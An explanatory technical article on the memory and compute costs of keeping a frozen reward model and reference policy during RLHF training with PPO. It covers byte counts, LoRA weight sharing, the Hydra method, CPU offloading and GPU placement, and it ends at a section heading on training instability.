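# Costs and failure modes of keeping a separate reward model and reference policy in memory during RLHF training

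## The models in an RLHF run and what each one does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A pretrained language model continues text roughly as text on the internet tends to continue, which is often not what someone giving an instruction wants. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, but most people can pick the better of two answers, so RLHF starts from those choices. A second neural network learns to predict them, and the language model then trains against that network's scores.

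The results were good enough to make the method standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A classical RLHF run uses four large networks. One is the policy, the language model being trained. The other three are never deployed and only help compute the training signal. They include the reward model, which scores answers, and the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model used to limit how far the policy drifts. Both take up memory and time, and each has its own failure modes.

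### Three stages

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the pretrained model to reproduce those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model, usually called the SFT model, already follows instructions passably, and most of the later models start from it.

The reward model is trained on human preferences. The developers sample several responses to the same prompt and ask labelers which they prefer. Two responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one, make a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields many pairs per ranking: a ranking of nine responses contains 36. The reward model is a language model whose last layer, which produced probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), has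 been replaced with one that produces a single number. Given a prompt x and a response y, it outputs a score r(x, y).

The labels are choices and the output is a score, so something has to connect the two. That something is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores turn into choices. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one, then

$$p(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

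Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings work the same way: as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) points out, a gap in Elo points estimates the probability that one player beats another. Training the reward model means choosing its weights so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

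$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs. A pair that the reward model orders correctly with a lead of 1 contributes 0.31. If it has the same pair the wrong way round by 1, the contribution is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so the data leave the zero point of the scale open.

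The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates responses to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores these responses without human input, and an algorithm, as standard proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Reinforcement learning is the usual method because text consists of discrete tokens, so a gradient can't pass from the score back through the text to the policy's weights.

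If the score were all that counted, the policy would be free to go anywhere that the reward model happens to score highly. So the objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and the expectation is over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. β sets the penalty per nat. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

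*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty encourages variety and deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, which matters because the reward model's scores for very different text are extrapolations.

In practice PPO never computes the KL divergence exactly. It works with a penalized reward for each response:

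$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model scores a response at 1.2 and β is 0.1. The response's log-probability is −40 under the policy and −45 under the reference policy, a difference of 5 nats, so the policy is now about 150 times as likely as the reference policy to produce this exact text. The penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the penalized reward is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. If the two log-probabilities were swapped, the penalty would become a bonus of 0.5, for a total of 1.7. Although a single response can receive a bonus, the average penalty over the policy's responses is never negative, because it is β times a KL divergence.

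The frozen reference and the learned reward came from separate papers. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a recurrent network on melodies and then improved it by reinforcement learning, with rules of music theory as the reward and a penalty for divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. (They called the fixed copy the "Reward RNN", although it did the job of what is now called a reference policy.) A year later, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* introduced the learned reward, training a reward function on people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the two to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labelers picked the best of four texts, whereas Stiennon and colleagues later used pairs.

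### Four models

The fourth network in a PPO run is the critic, also called the value model. The reward arrives only once, at the end of a response that may be hundreds of tokens long, and doesn't show which tokens earned it. At each token, the critic predicts the reward the full response will receive. PPO can then credit or penalize the policy at each token, depending on whether it did better or worse than predicted.

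| Model | What it outputs | Weights during reinforcement learning | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A response, one token at a time | Trained | SFT model |
| Critic | Expected reward at each token | Trained | Reward model |
| Reward model | One score for a finished response | Frozen | SFT model with a new last layer |
| Reference policy | Log-probability of each token in a given response | Frozen | SFT model |

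The policy and the reference policy are identical at the first step, so the log-ratio of every response is zero and so is the penalty. The penalty takes effect only as training moves the policy away from the reference.

Real runs depart from the textbook arrangement in the table. Stiennon and colleagues kept the policy, critic and reward model at the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a critic of the same size, for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They had found that a 175-billion-parameter reward model trained less stably, which made it a worse starting point for the critic, and that it would have greatly increased the computation. They started their reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public language datasets, rather than from the SFT model, "mostly for historical reasons", and other starting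 points gave similar results. The critic and reward model can also be much larger than the policy. In *HybridFlow*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) mention pairing a 7-billion-parameter policy with a critic and reward model of 70 billion.

Three or four of these networks descend from the same model, but there are reasons not to have them share weights. Ziegler and colleagues tried using one network with separate outputs for policy and reward, hoping to save computation and perhaps keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation by the policy. They could not get it to work despite several attempts. They had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model and 2 million training episodes for the policy, so keeping the shared network good at both tasks meant going over the labels so many times that it overfitted them. Stiennon and colleagues reported that when the critic and policy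 share weights, the critic's updates can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. The reference policy needs separate weights because they must stay fixed while the policy's weights change.

The critic is the easiest of the four models to do without. Some later algorithms omit it, including ReMax, which generates an extra response to reduce the variance of its gradient estimates.

### One iteration

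Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, break one PPO iteration down into six calls on the four models.

1. **Generate responses.** The policy produces a response to each prompt in a batch, one token at a time. Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 512.
2. **Score them.** The reward model takes in each prompt together with its finished response and outputs one number.
3. **Get reference log-probabilities.** The reference policy processes the same text and outputs the log-probability that it assigns to each token. It generates nothing of its own.
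4. **Get critic values.** The critic processes the text as well and outputs its prediction at every token.
5. **Update the policy.** PPO compares the penalized rewards with the critic's predictions, then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than predicted and lowers the probability of the others.
6. **Update the critic.** The critic's weights change so that its predictions come closer to the rewards that the responses actually received.

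The updated policy then generates the next batch. InstructGPT's training ran to 256,000 responses, which at 512 a batch makes 500 rounds.

Reward scores, reference log-probabilities and critic values depend only on the finished responses, so a system with enough hardware can compute all three at once. The policy and critic updates can start only after all three are ready. The reward model and reference policy run only single forward passes, with no gradients or weight changes.

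In the penalized reward, the reward model's score counts at the final token, whereas Ouyang and colleagues applied the KL penalty at each token. In the worked example, the 5 nats would be the sum of many small differences along the response, some of them possibly negative. If the policy now strongly favours a token that the reference policy does not, the penalty for that token applies at that token.

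PPO also clips its updates, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. With a clip ratio of 0.2, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, raising the probability of a token that did better than predicted stops improving the objective once that probability is 20% higher than when the policy generated the response. This limits the size of one update, but the comparison is with the policy at the start of the current iteration, so 500 small steps in the same direction could still carry the policy a long way. The reference policy stays fixed between iterations, so the KL penalty measures the total change.

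### The policy that maximizes the objective

The objective has an exact solution, and its derivation takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt x. The quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reward r(x, y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(x, y)/β), so it can move inside the other logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

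This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing by its sum, Z(x), turns it into a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With that substitution the objective becomes

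$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The policy does not affect Z(x). The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best possible policy is π*, which is obtained by multiplying the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and normalizing.

The ideal policy π* is the reference policy reweighted by reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring one becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.02. A small β therefore turns small differences in score into near-certain preferences, even when those differences are reward model errors. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π*, however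 high its score.

The formula also implies that under π*, every response to a given prompt has the same penalized reward, β log Z(x). If one response has a penalized reward of 0.7 and another response to the same prompt has 0.9, the policy is not yet optimal and could still gain by shifting probability from the first to the second.

The formula for π* can't be used directly in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. In one of the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, continuations were only 24 tokens long, but GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10¹¹² of them. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model by drawing many samples from the reference policy and reweighting them, which was practical only at low KL divergence. A policy trained with PPO on 2 million continuations fell well short of that estimate, and longer training closed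 most of the gap. π* is therefore best understood as the target of PPO training, which a given run may or may not come near. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, later used the same formula in reverse, to derive a reward from a policy.

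## How much memory and time the extra models take

An ordinary fine-tuning run keeps one model in GPU memory. A PPO run keeps four: the policy and critic, which are trained, and the reward model and reference policy, which are frozen. A model in training takes about nine times the memory of the same model frozen, so if all four are the same size, the PPO run takes a little over twice the memory of the fine-tuning run. The critic takes nearly half of the PPO total, and the reward model and reference policy together take a tenth. The frozen models take a larger share when the reward model is much larger than the two trained models, or when a more memory-efficient training method has reduced what the trained models need.

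### Counting bytes

In a 16-bit format each parameter takes 2 bytes, so the weights of a model with N parameters take 2N bytes. For a model with 7 billion parameters (7B), the weights take 14 GB, and a frozen model needs little memory beyond that.

Training also needs memory for gradients and optimizer state. Sheng and colleagues used a common arrangement, with weights in 16-bit numbers and gradients and optimizer state in 32-bit numbers of 4 bytes each. Each parameter has one gradient, and the optimizer, usually Adam, keeps three more numbers per parameter: a running average of the gradient, a running average of its square, and a 32-bit copy of the weight. The copy preserves small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding, since a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit weight.

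| What the GPU holds | Bytes per parameter, trained model | Bytes per parameter, frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 |
| 32-bit gradients | 4 | 0 |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 0 |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 2 |

Some texts give 16N for a trained model instead of 18N because they count gradients at 16 bits, which saves 2 bytes per parameter. The right figure depends on the training software, and the difference is about a tenth of the total for a PPO run.

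Four 7B models then come to 280 GB:

| Model | Bytes | Memory at 7B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 18N | 126 GB | 45% |
| Critic | 18N | 126 GB | 45% |
| Reward model | 2N | 14 GB | 5% |
| Reference policy | 2N | 14 GB | 5% |
| Total | 40N | 280 GB | 100% |

Several of the experiments below use Nvidia's A100 GPU, the larger version of which has 80 GB of memory. This run needs at least four of the 80 GB GPUs before it generates any tokens.

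Removing both frozen models would save 28 GB, while removing the critic would save 126 GB. The critic is therefore the first place to look for memory savings, and some later algorithms replace it with the average reward of a group of responses. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes PPO's memory needs as approaching 4N because PPO uses four models of similar size. This is reasonable as a parameter count, but it implies that all four models need the same amount of memory.

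### A reward model larger than the policy

The reference policy is normally a copy of the starting policy, so its size is fixed, and it adds one ninth to the memory the policy takes. The reward model's size is a choice. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, argue that it should be larger than the policy because it has to tell the policy's better answers from its worse ones. They compare it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which tries to spot fake images produced by a second network. They say experience with those networks shows that the discriminator should be the stronger of the two. The analogy gives some reason to use a larger reward model, but one isn't strictly required, since Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175B policy against a 6B reward model.

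Suppose a developer uses a 70B reward model with a 7B policy and a 7B critic. The reward model takes 140 GB, more than the policy with all its gradients and optimizer state. Together, the frozen reward model and reference policy take 154 GB of the 406 GB total, or 38%. Without a critic, they would take more than half of the total.

However, the critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so a run with a 70B reward model tends to have a 70B critic too. That critic takes 1,260 GB, which brings the frozen reward model and reference policy back to a tenth of the total memory.

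| Set-up | Policy | Critic | Reward model | Reference policy | Total | Frozen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at 7B | 126 GB | 126 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB | 280 GB | 10% |
| 70B reward model, the rest at 7B | 126 GB | 126 GB | 140 GB | 14 GB | 406 GB | 38% |
| 70B reward model, no critic | 126 GB | 0 | 140 GB | 14 GB | 280 GB | 55% |
| 70B reward model and critic | 126 GB | 1,260 GB | 140 GB | 14 GB | 1,540 GB | 10% |
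| InstructGPT's largest sizes | 3,150 GB | 108 GB | 12 GB | 350 GB | 3,620 GB | 10% |

(The last row applies the 18N and 2N rule to the sizes that Ouyang and colleagues chose. It is not a measurement of their run.)

Frozen models take up 10% of the memory whenever each one is paired with a trained model of the same size, because a frozen model with N parameters takes 2N bytes and its trained counterpart takes 18N. The share rises only when a frozen model has no such counterpart. Examples are a large reward model used without an equally large critic, and an ensemble of reward models, where each extra member adds 2 bytes per parameter.

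### What the count leaves out

During a training step, a GPU holds activations in addition to weights and optimizer state. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the backward pass needs them to compute gradients. A frozen model has no backward pass, so the GPU can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them.

During generation, the policy stores two vectors per layer for each token so far, the keys and values of the attention mechanism, to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token. This KV cache takes about half a megabyte per token in the original Llama 7B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A 1,000-token text takes about half a gigabyte, and 64 of them at once take about 34 GB, more than the reward model and reference policy combined.

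The last layer can also use a lot of memory, because it outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. Mei and colleagues worked with Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. They estimated that this step takes 250 GB for 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each. On their cluster of 128 GPUs, that left room for a critic of only 13B beside a 70B policy. The reference policy has to produce these numbers too, but it can process the text in slices and keep just one log-probability per token. The reward model doesn't have this problem, because its last layer outputs a single score.

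The frozen reward model and reference policy also take time. If one forward pass over a batch of responses is one unit of work, a backward pass takes about two units, so an update takes three. Generation takes one unit, the three scoring passes take three, and the updates of the policy and critic take six. The two frozen models account for two of these ten units, or a fifth of the arithmetic, which is twice their share of the memory.

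The frozen reward model and reference policy probably take a smaller share of the running time. The policy generates tokens one at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused, while the frozen models process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Sheng and colleagues found that generating with the policy and training it took 58.9% of the time in one of their runs. If the rest divided in proportion to the arithmetic, the critic would account for about 27% and the frozen models for about 14%. These estimates are rough because some of the remaining time went to moving data.

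The last omission is the time GPUs spend idle. Each stage of an iteration needs the results of the one before, so if the models are on separate GPUs, some of those GPUs are always waiting for others. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, putting the policy and critic on separate devices wastes a third of the GPU time.

All this helps explain why two estimates of PPO's memory use relative to ordinary fine-tuning differ. The byte count gives 40N for PPO and 18N for fine-tuning, a ratio of 2.2. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) puts the ratio at over 3.

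Part of the gap probably comes from ZeRO-1, the scheme used to spread the work over eight GPUs. It divides the optimizer state among the GPUs but leaves each one with a full set of weights and gradients. On each GPU, a trained model then takes 2N for weights, 4N for gradients and 12N ÷ 8 = 1.5N for its slice of the optimizer state, or 7.5N in total. A frozen model still takes 2N because it has no optimizer state to divide. PPO therefore takes 19N, 2.5 times the 7.5N for a single trained model, and the frozen pair's share rises from 10% to 21%.

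The rest would have to be working memory. For full PPO on Llama 7B, Santacroce and colleagues estimate a total of 220 GB per GPU, including 111.8 GB for the models and 101.3 GB for activations. A run that generates text, stores its scores and log-probabilities, and trains two models could plausibly need more than three times the working memory of a run that trains one, but this is an inference from their figures.

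The 220 GB figure is an estimate. Full PPO did not fit on their hardware, so they ran it on a much smaller model, OPT 1.3B, and scaled the result up. They took the scaling factor from a form of PPO that uses less memory, which they could run at both sizes. The estimate is accurate only if memory use grows at the same rate with model size for both forms.

### Switching an adapter off

PPO takes less memory when it trains LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, and leaves the base model's weights frozen. Only the adapter then needs gradients and optimizer state. An adapter with 100 million weights takes 1.8 GB at 18 bytes per weight, so the memory for a 7B model in training drops from 126 GB to about 16 GB. The four models together take 60 GB instead of 280 GB.

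Adapters remove most of the memory use, but the frozen reward model and reference policy still take 28 GB, which is 47% of what remains.

They also make much of it unnecessary. The policy is now the SFT model plus an adapter, and the reference policy is the SFT model without one. There is no reason to store the SFT model twice. Santacroce and colleagues describe the trick, which they call dynamic LoRA:

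1. The policy generates responses with its adapter on.
2. The software switches the adapter off. The same weights are now the reference policy, and one forward pass gives the reference log-probabilities.
3. The software switches the adapter back on and updates it.

The critic and the reward model can share weights in the same way, since the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. If both pairs share weights, memory holds two full models instead of four. Santacroce and colleagues report that sharing between the critic and reward model saves about 20% of memory and performs as well as PPO with adapters and four separate models. That figure is consistent with removing one 13-GB copy from a total of 68 GB, so sharing within both pairs should save about 40%.

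Sharing one set of base weights among the models saves memory but not computation, because the frozen models' forward passes still have to run. The passes also have to run at separate times, since the shared weights can't act as the policy and the reference policy at once. The developer also has to train an adapter rather than the whole model.

The evidence that adapters are good enough is fairly encouraging. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that LoRA policies matched the performance of fully trained ones and converged in a similar number of steps. Kutalev and Markoff saw no significant difference in quality between fully trained reward models and those trained through adapters.

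Measured savings are smaller than the byte count implies. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reinforcement learning stage with adapters needed 74–80% of the usual peak memory and ran 1.15 to 1.24 times as fast. In the example above, memory fell from 280 GB to 60 GB, about 21% of the original. Peak memory includes activations, which adapters do little to reduce, and the paper notes that the savings also depend on text length and hardware.

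### One trunk with two heads

Dynamic LoRA still leaves two full models, one that generates text and one that scores it. Santacroce and colleagues then merged these too, in a method they call Hydra. A single network (the trunk) has two final layers, or heads. One head outputs next-token probabilities and the other outputs a reward.

Ziegler and colleagues abandoned a shared network because it overfitted their small set of labels. Santacroce and colleagues did not have this problem, which they attribute to having a preference pair for every sample, so that both heads had enough examples. Hydra's first stage trains the trunk and both heads on these pairs. The loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the preferred response plus about 0.1 times the reward model's loss. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the trunk's own weights stay fixed and it gets two adapters, one for the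 policy and one for the critic. The network generates text with the policy adapter on and predicts rewards with the critic adapter on. With both off, a single forward pass gives both the reference log-probabilities and the reward, so Hydra saves a forward pass as well as a copy of the weights.

Hydra also restricts the training data. The first stage needs preference pairs, so an ordinary SFT dataset with one good answer per prompt isn't enough. When labelers have ranked several responses, only pairs that include the best one are suitable, because the writing head would learn to imitate mediocre answers from the others. The reward model also has to be the same size as the policy. A developer who would have chosen a smaller reward model saves less by switching to Hydra, and one who wants a larger reward model can't use it.

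These are the measurements for Llama 7B, per 80-GB GPU, on texts of 800 tokens:

| Method | Batch size | Models | Activations | Total memory | Generation and scoring, per sample | Update, per sample | Total time, per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (scaled estimate) | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB | not run | not run | not run |
| LoRA-PPO | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB | 17.23 s | 1.52 s | 18.75 s |
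| Hydra, one shared adapter | 4 | 14.3 GB | 51.4 GB | 67.9 GB | 4.63 s | 0.38 s | 5.01 s |
| Hydra, two adapters | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB | 4.88 s | 1.59 s | 6.47 s |

Hydra used slightly more memory than LoRA-PPO here because the 37 GB it freed by dropping three copies of the model went to a batch four times as large. The time per sample fell by 65%. Almost all of the gain came from generation and scoring, which went from 17.23 to 4.88 seconds, while the update took about as long as before. The larger batch alone is enough to explain the speed-up, since 17.23 divided by 4 is 4.3.

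Keeping extra copies of a model can therefore slow training even when it doesn't increase total memory use. These GPUs were full either way, but with four copies on board, LoRA-PPO had room to generate only one response at a time, which would have added hours to training. For the same reason, it could not run on texts of 2,048 tokens, which the Hydra versions could handle.

Santacroce and colleagues also tried going one step further, with one adapter for both the policy and the critic. This saved another 3 GB and 1.5 seconds per sample, and it failed. The table gives each method's average win rate against all the others, with GPT-4 as the judge:

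| Method | Llama 7B, four datasets | OPT 1.3B, two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| LoRA-PPO | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Hydra before reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| Hydra, one shared adapter | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| Hydra, two adapters | 55.5 | 52.3 |

At 7B, the shared adapter had an overall win rate of 46.5, compared with 55.5 for two adapters. This was lower than the SFT model, which had no reinforcement learning. The shared adapter had the best win rate of all on one dataset, a mixture of chatbot conversations, but dropped to 40.4 on questions from Stack Exchange, where the model kept repeating its answers despite several attempts to fix the problem. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that combining the two models makes PPO's instability worse.

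The other surprise is that plain LoRA-PPO beat Hydra at 1.3B, by 56.6 to 52.3. One possible explanation in the paper is that a small model lacks the capacity to write and score with the same weights. Hydra scored only 43.5 before reinforcement learning, against 49.1 for the ordinary SFT model, which supports this explanation. But the 1.3B model is from OPT, an older and different model family, so size was not the only thing that changed. The reversal also comes entirely from one of the two datasets, and Hydra was slightly ahead on the other. These results aren't enough to conclude that sharing a trunk works above some particular size.

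Kutalev and Markoff used a related arrangement to fit PPO for 7B and 29B policies onto their A100 cluster. They kept only the SFT model in GPU memory in full, and the policy, critic and reward model were sets of adapters and heads on top of it. Because the models share this base, the reward model has to be the same size as the policy, although Kutalev and Markoff advise making it larger.

### Moving idle models to CPU memory

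Developers who want separate models of different sizes can still move them off the GPU when they are idle. Each training iteration uses the reward model and the reference policy once. Between uses, the software can keep their weights in the computer's main memory, which is larger and much cheaper than GPU memory, and copy them to the GPU when needed.

Keeping the models in CPU memory adds the time needed to copy them to the GPU. An A100 can realistically receive about 25 GB a second from CPU memory, so a 7B reward model takes a little over half a second to copy, and the reference policy takes the same again. If an iteration lasts a minute, the delay is about 2%. A 70B reward model would take 5.6 seconds over one such connection, though it would have to be spread over several GPUs anyway, each with its own connection.

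Frozen models are particularly well suited to offloading to CPU memory because their weights never change. The CPU copy stays valid, so the software can overwrite the GPU copy after use without copying it back. A 7B critic would have to be copied in both directions along with its gradients and optimizer state, which would move 252 GB and take about ten seconds per round trip.

Mei and colleagues make a similar distinction in their system, ReaL. They call gradients and optimizer state static memory, which stays in place until the run ends. Weights that the software can move, caches and activations are active memory, which occupies a GPU only while a task needs it. A frozen model uses only active memory. ReaL also copies weights between CPU and GPU in the background while the GPU computes, which can hide part of the delay.

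Sheng and colleagues' system, HybridFlow, uses CPU memory for other data. Once the responses are complete, it moves the generation cache there from the GPU, along with a second set of policy weights that only generation uses. They left optimizer-state offloading off in their speed tests to keep the comparison with other systems fair.

### Sharing GPUs or splitting them up

A large run has dozens of GPUs, and someone has to decide which models go where. If all the models share all the GPUs, they take turns and every GPU has work at each stage. If each model has its own GPUs, several models can work at the same time, but they spend part of each iteration waiting. With four models there are 15 ways to group them, and the main open-source systems chose differently:

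| System | Where the models go |
|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | All four share the same GPUs and take turns |
| NeMo-Aligner | Policy and reference policy on one group of GPUs, critic and reward model on another |
| OpenRLHF, early 2024 version | Each model on its own GPUs, with a second copy of the policy for generation |
| OpenRLHF, later 2024 version | Policy with reference policy, critic with reward model, and a third group for generation only |
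| HybridFlow | Any grouping; a search picks the fastest before the run |
| ReaL | A separate choice for each of the six model calls, with weights moving between GPUs during the run |

Using separate GPUs for generation takes extra time because the updated policy has to be copied to them in every iteration. For a 70B policy, that means moving 140 GB, and Sheng and colleagues cite a case in which the transfer took up to 36.4% of the iteration time. Mei and colleagues point out that in the later OpenRLHF version, the generation GPUs also sit idle while the policy is training.

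Sheng and colleagues compared different ways of grouping the models on GPUs within the same system, so that only the placement varied. With four models of equal size and 16 to 64 GPUs, putting all the models on the same GPUs was fastest. On 96 GPUs, and on 128 with 34B models, it was faster to put the policy and reference policy on one half of the GPUs and the critic and reward model on the other. Giving each model its own GPUs was fastest only with 13B models on 128 GPUs. Because the batch size stayed the same, each GPU in a large cluster had less work and spent relatively more time communicating, so splitting up the models made better use of the hardware.

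In that last case, the best plan gave 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the critic, and 16 each to the reward model and the reference policy. The two frozen models occupied a quarter of the cluster, although by the byte count they needed only a tenth of the memory. A model with its own GPUs incurs their full cost even if it doesn't fill their memory.

Sheng and colleagues repeated the test with a 13B policy and reference policy and a 70B critic and reward model. On up to 64 GPUs, putting all four models on the same GPUs beat the other groupings by 44.8% on average. On 128 GPUs, the best plan gave half the cluster to the critic, and the other three models shared the rest. This fits the byte count, in which the critic takes about three quarters of the memory. Even at 70B, the reward model shared its GPUs with other models in the best plan.

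ReaL takes this further by letting the same model use different GPUs for different tasks. The critic might score responses on one set of GPUs and train on another. On a 64-GPU cluster this gives more than 10¹⁶ possible plans, so the software estimates running times from brief measurements and searches for a fast plan, which takes a few minutes. When the policy and critic were both 7B, the plan it found trained them side by side on separate GPUs. With a 70B policy and a 7B critic, the plan trained them one after the other across the whole cluster, since the small model would have finished early and left its GPUs idle. ReaL's plans were on average 54% faster than a standard plan that applied one strategy to all the models, and 81% faster with texts of 8,192 tokens.

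Both groups also report larger gains over their competitors, up to 3.58 times for ReaL and up to 20.57 times for HybridFlow, but these gains are weaker evidence about where to put the extra models. The 20.57 figure comes from a comparison with NeMo-Aligner. Sheng and colleagues attribute that system's slowness mainly to its lack of a cache for generation, which is unrelated to placement.

### Putting the reward model on another machine

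The reward model takes in text and returns a number, so it can run as a service on a different machine. The training software sends it finished responses over the network. A batch of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each is about 2 MB, far less than the gigabytes of weights that move inside a training cluster. Sheng and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in HybridFlow, which can call reward functions that are not neural networks as remote functions.

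Running the reward model on a separate server frees the training GPUs from holding it, whatever its size, and the server can use older hardware or different software. The server still needs 140 GB of GPU memory for a 70B reward model, and if it serves only one run, it sits idle during generation and training. A server makes more sense when several runs share it, which is possible because a frozen reward model scores a given response the same way in every run. A critic can't be shared like this because it changes with the policy it belongs to.

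The reference policy could also run on separate hardware, returning one log-probability per token instead of one score per response. This would help less, because the reference policy already needs no extra memory when training uses adapters, and DPO can compute all of its reference log-probabilities before training starts.

### Reward models that write before they score

The reward models described so far read a response once and output a number. Some newer reward models are generative and write an assessment before giving a score. Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, with instructions on what to look for. A frozen 7B judge takes 14 GB, like any other frozen 7B model, but it needs additional time and working memory to generate text.

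An ordinary reward model shaped like the original Llama 7B needs about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations to read 64 texts of 1,000 tokens each, prompt included. On one A100 running at half its top speed, this takes around 6 seconds. A judge of the same size also has to read the texts, and then write, say, 500 tokens about each. For every new token, the GPU has to read the 14 GB of weights and, on average, roughly 42 GB of cache, which takes 28 milliseconds at 2,000 GB a second. Writing 500 tokens therefore takes 14 seconds, bringing the judge's total to about 20 seconds. By the end, its cache has grown to 50 GB, while the ordinary reward model needs none. Newer models have more compact caches, which would bring the total closer to 12 seconds. These are rough estimates for favourable conditions, and a real system would be slower.

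The way a judge evaluates responses can multiply the computation required. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 comparisons, whereas a scoring model would produce only eight scores. Taking a majority vote over five assessments multiplies the judge's computation by five. People also tend to choose large models as judges, and a 70B model has ten times the weights and arithmetic of a 7B model.

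A developer who uses an outside provider's model as the judge doesn't need memory for it, but is charged per token. At the lengths assumed above, judging the 256,000 responses in a run the size of InstructGPT's would require the judge to read 256 million tokens and write 128 million.

Using the judge before training instead of during it can avoid most of this overhead. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as Srivastava and Aggarwal describe it, a language model replaces the human labelers, and its preferences train an ordinary reward model. The judge labels the preference data once, and scoring a response during training again takes a single forward pass. However, the learned reward model can be wrong about responses the judge never labeled.

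Some tasks do not need a reward model. If a program can check the answer, by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution, the check supplies the reward and takes no GPU memory. The reference policy, if the developer keeps one, is then the only frozen model left.

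## Why a learned reward makes training unstable

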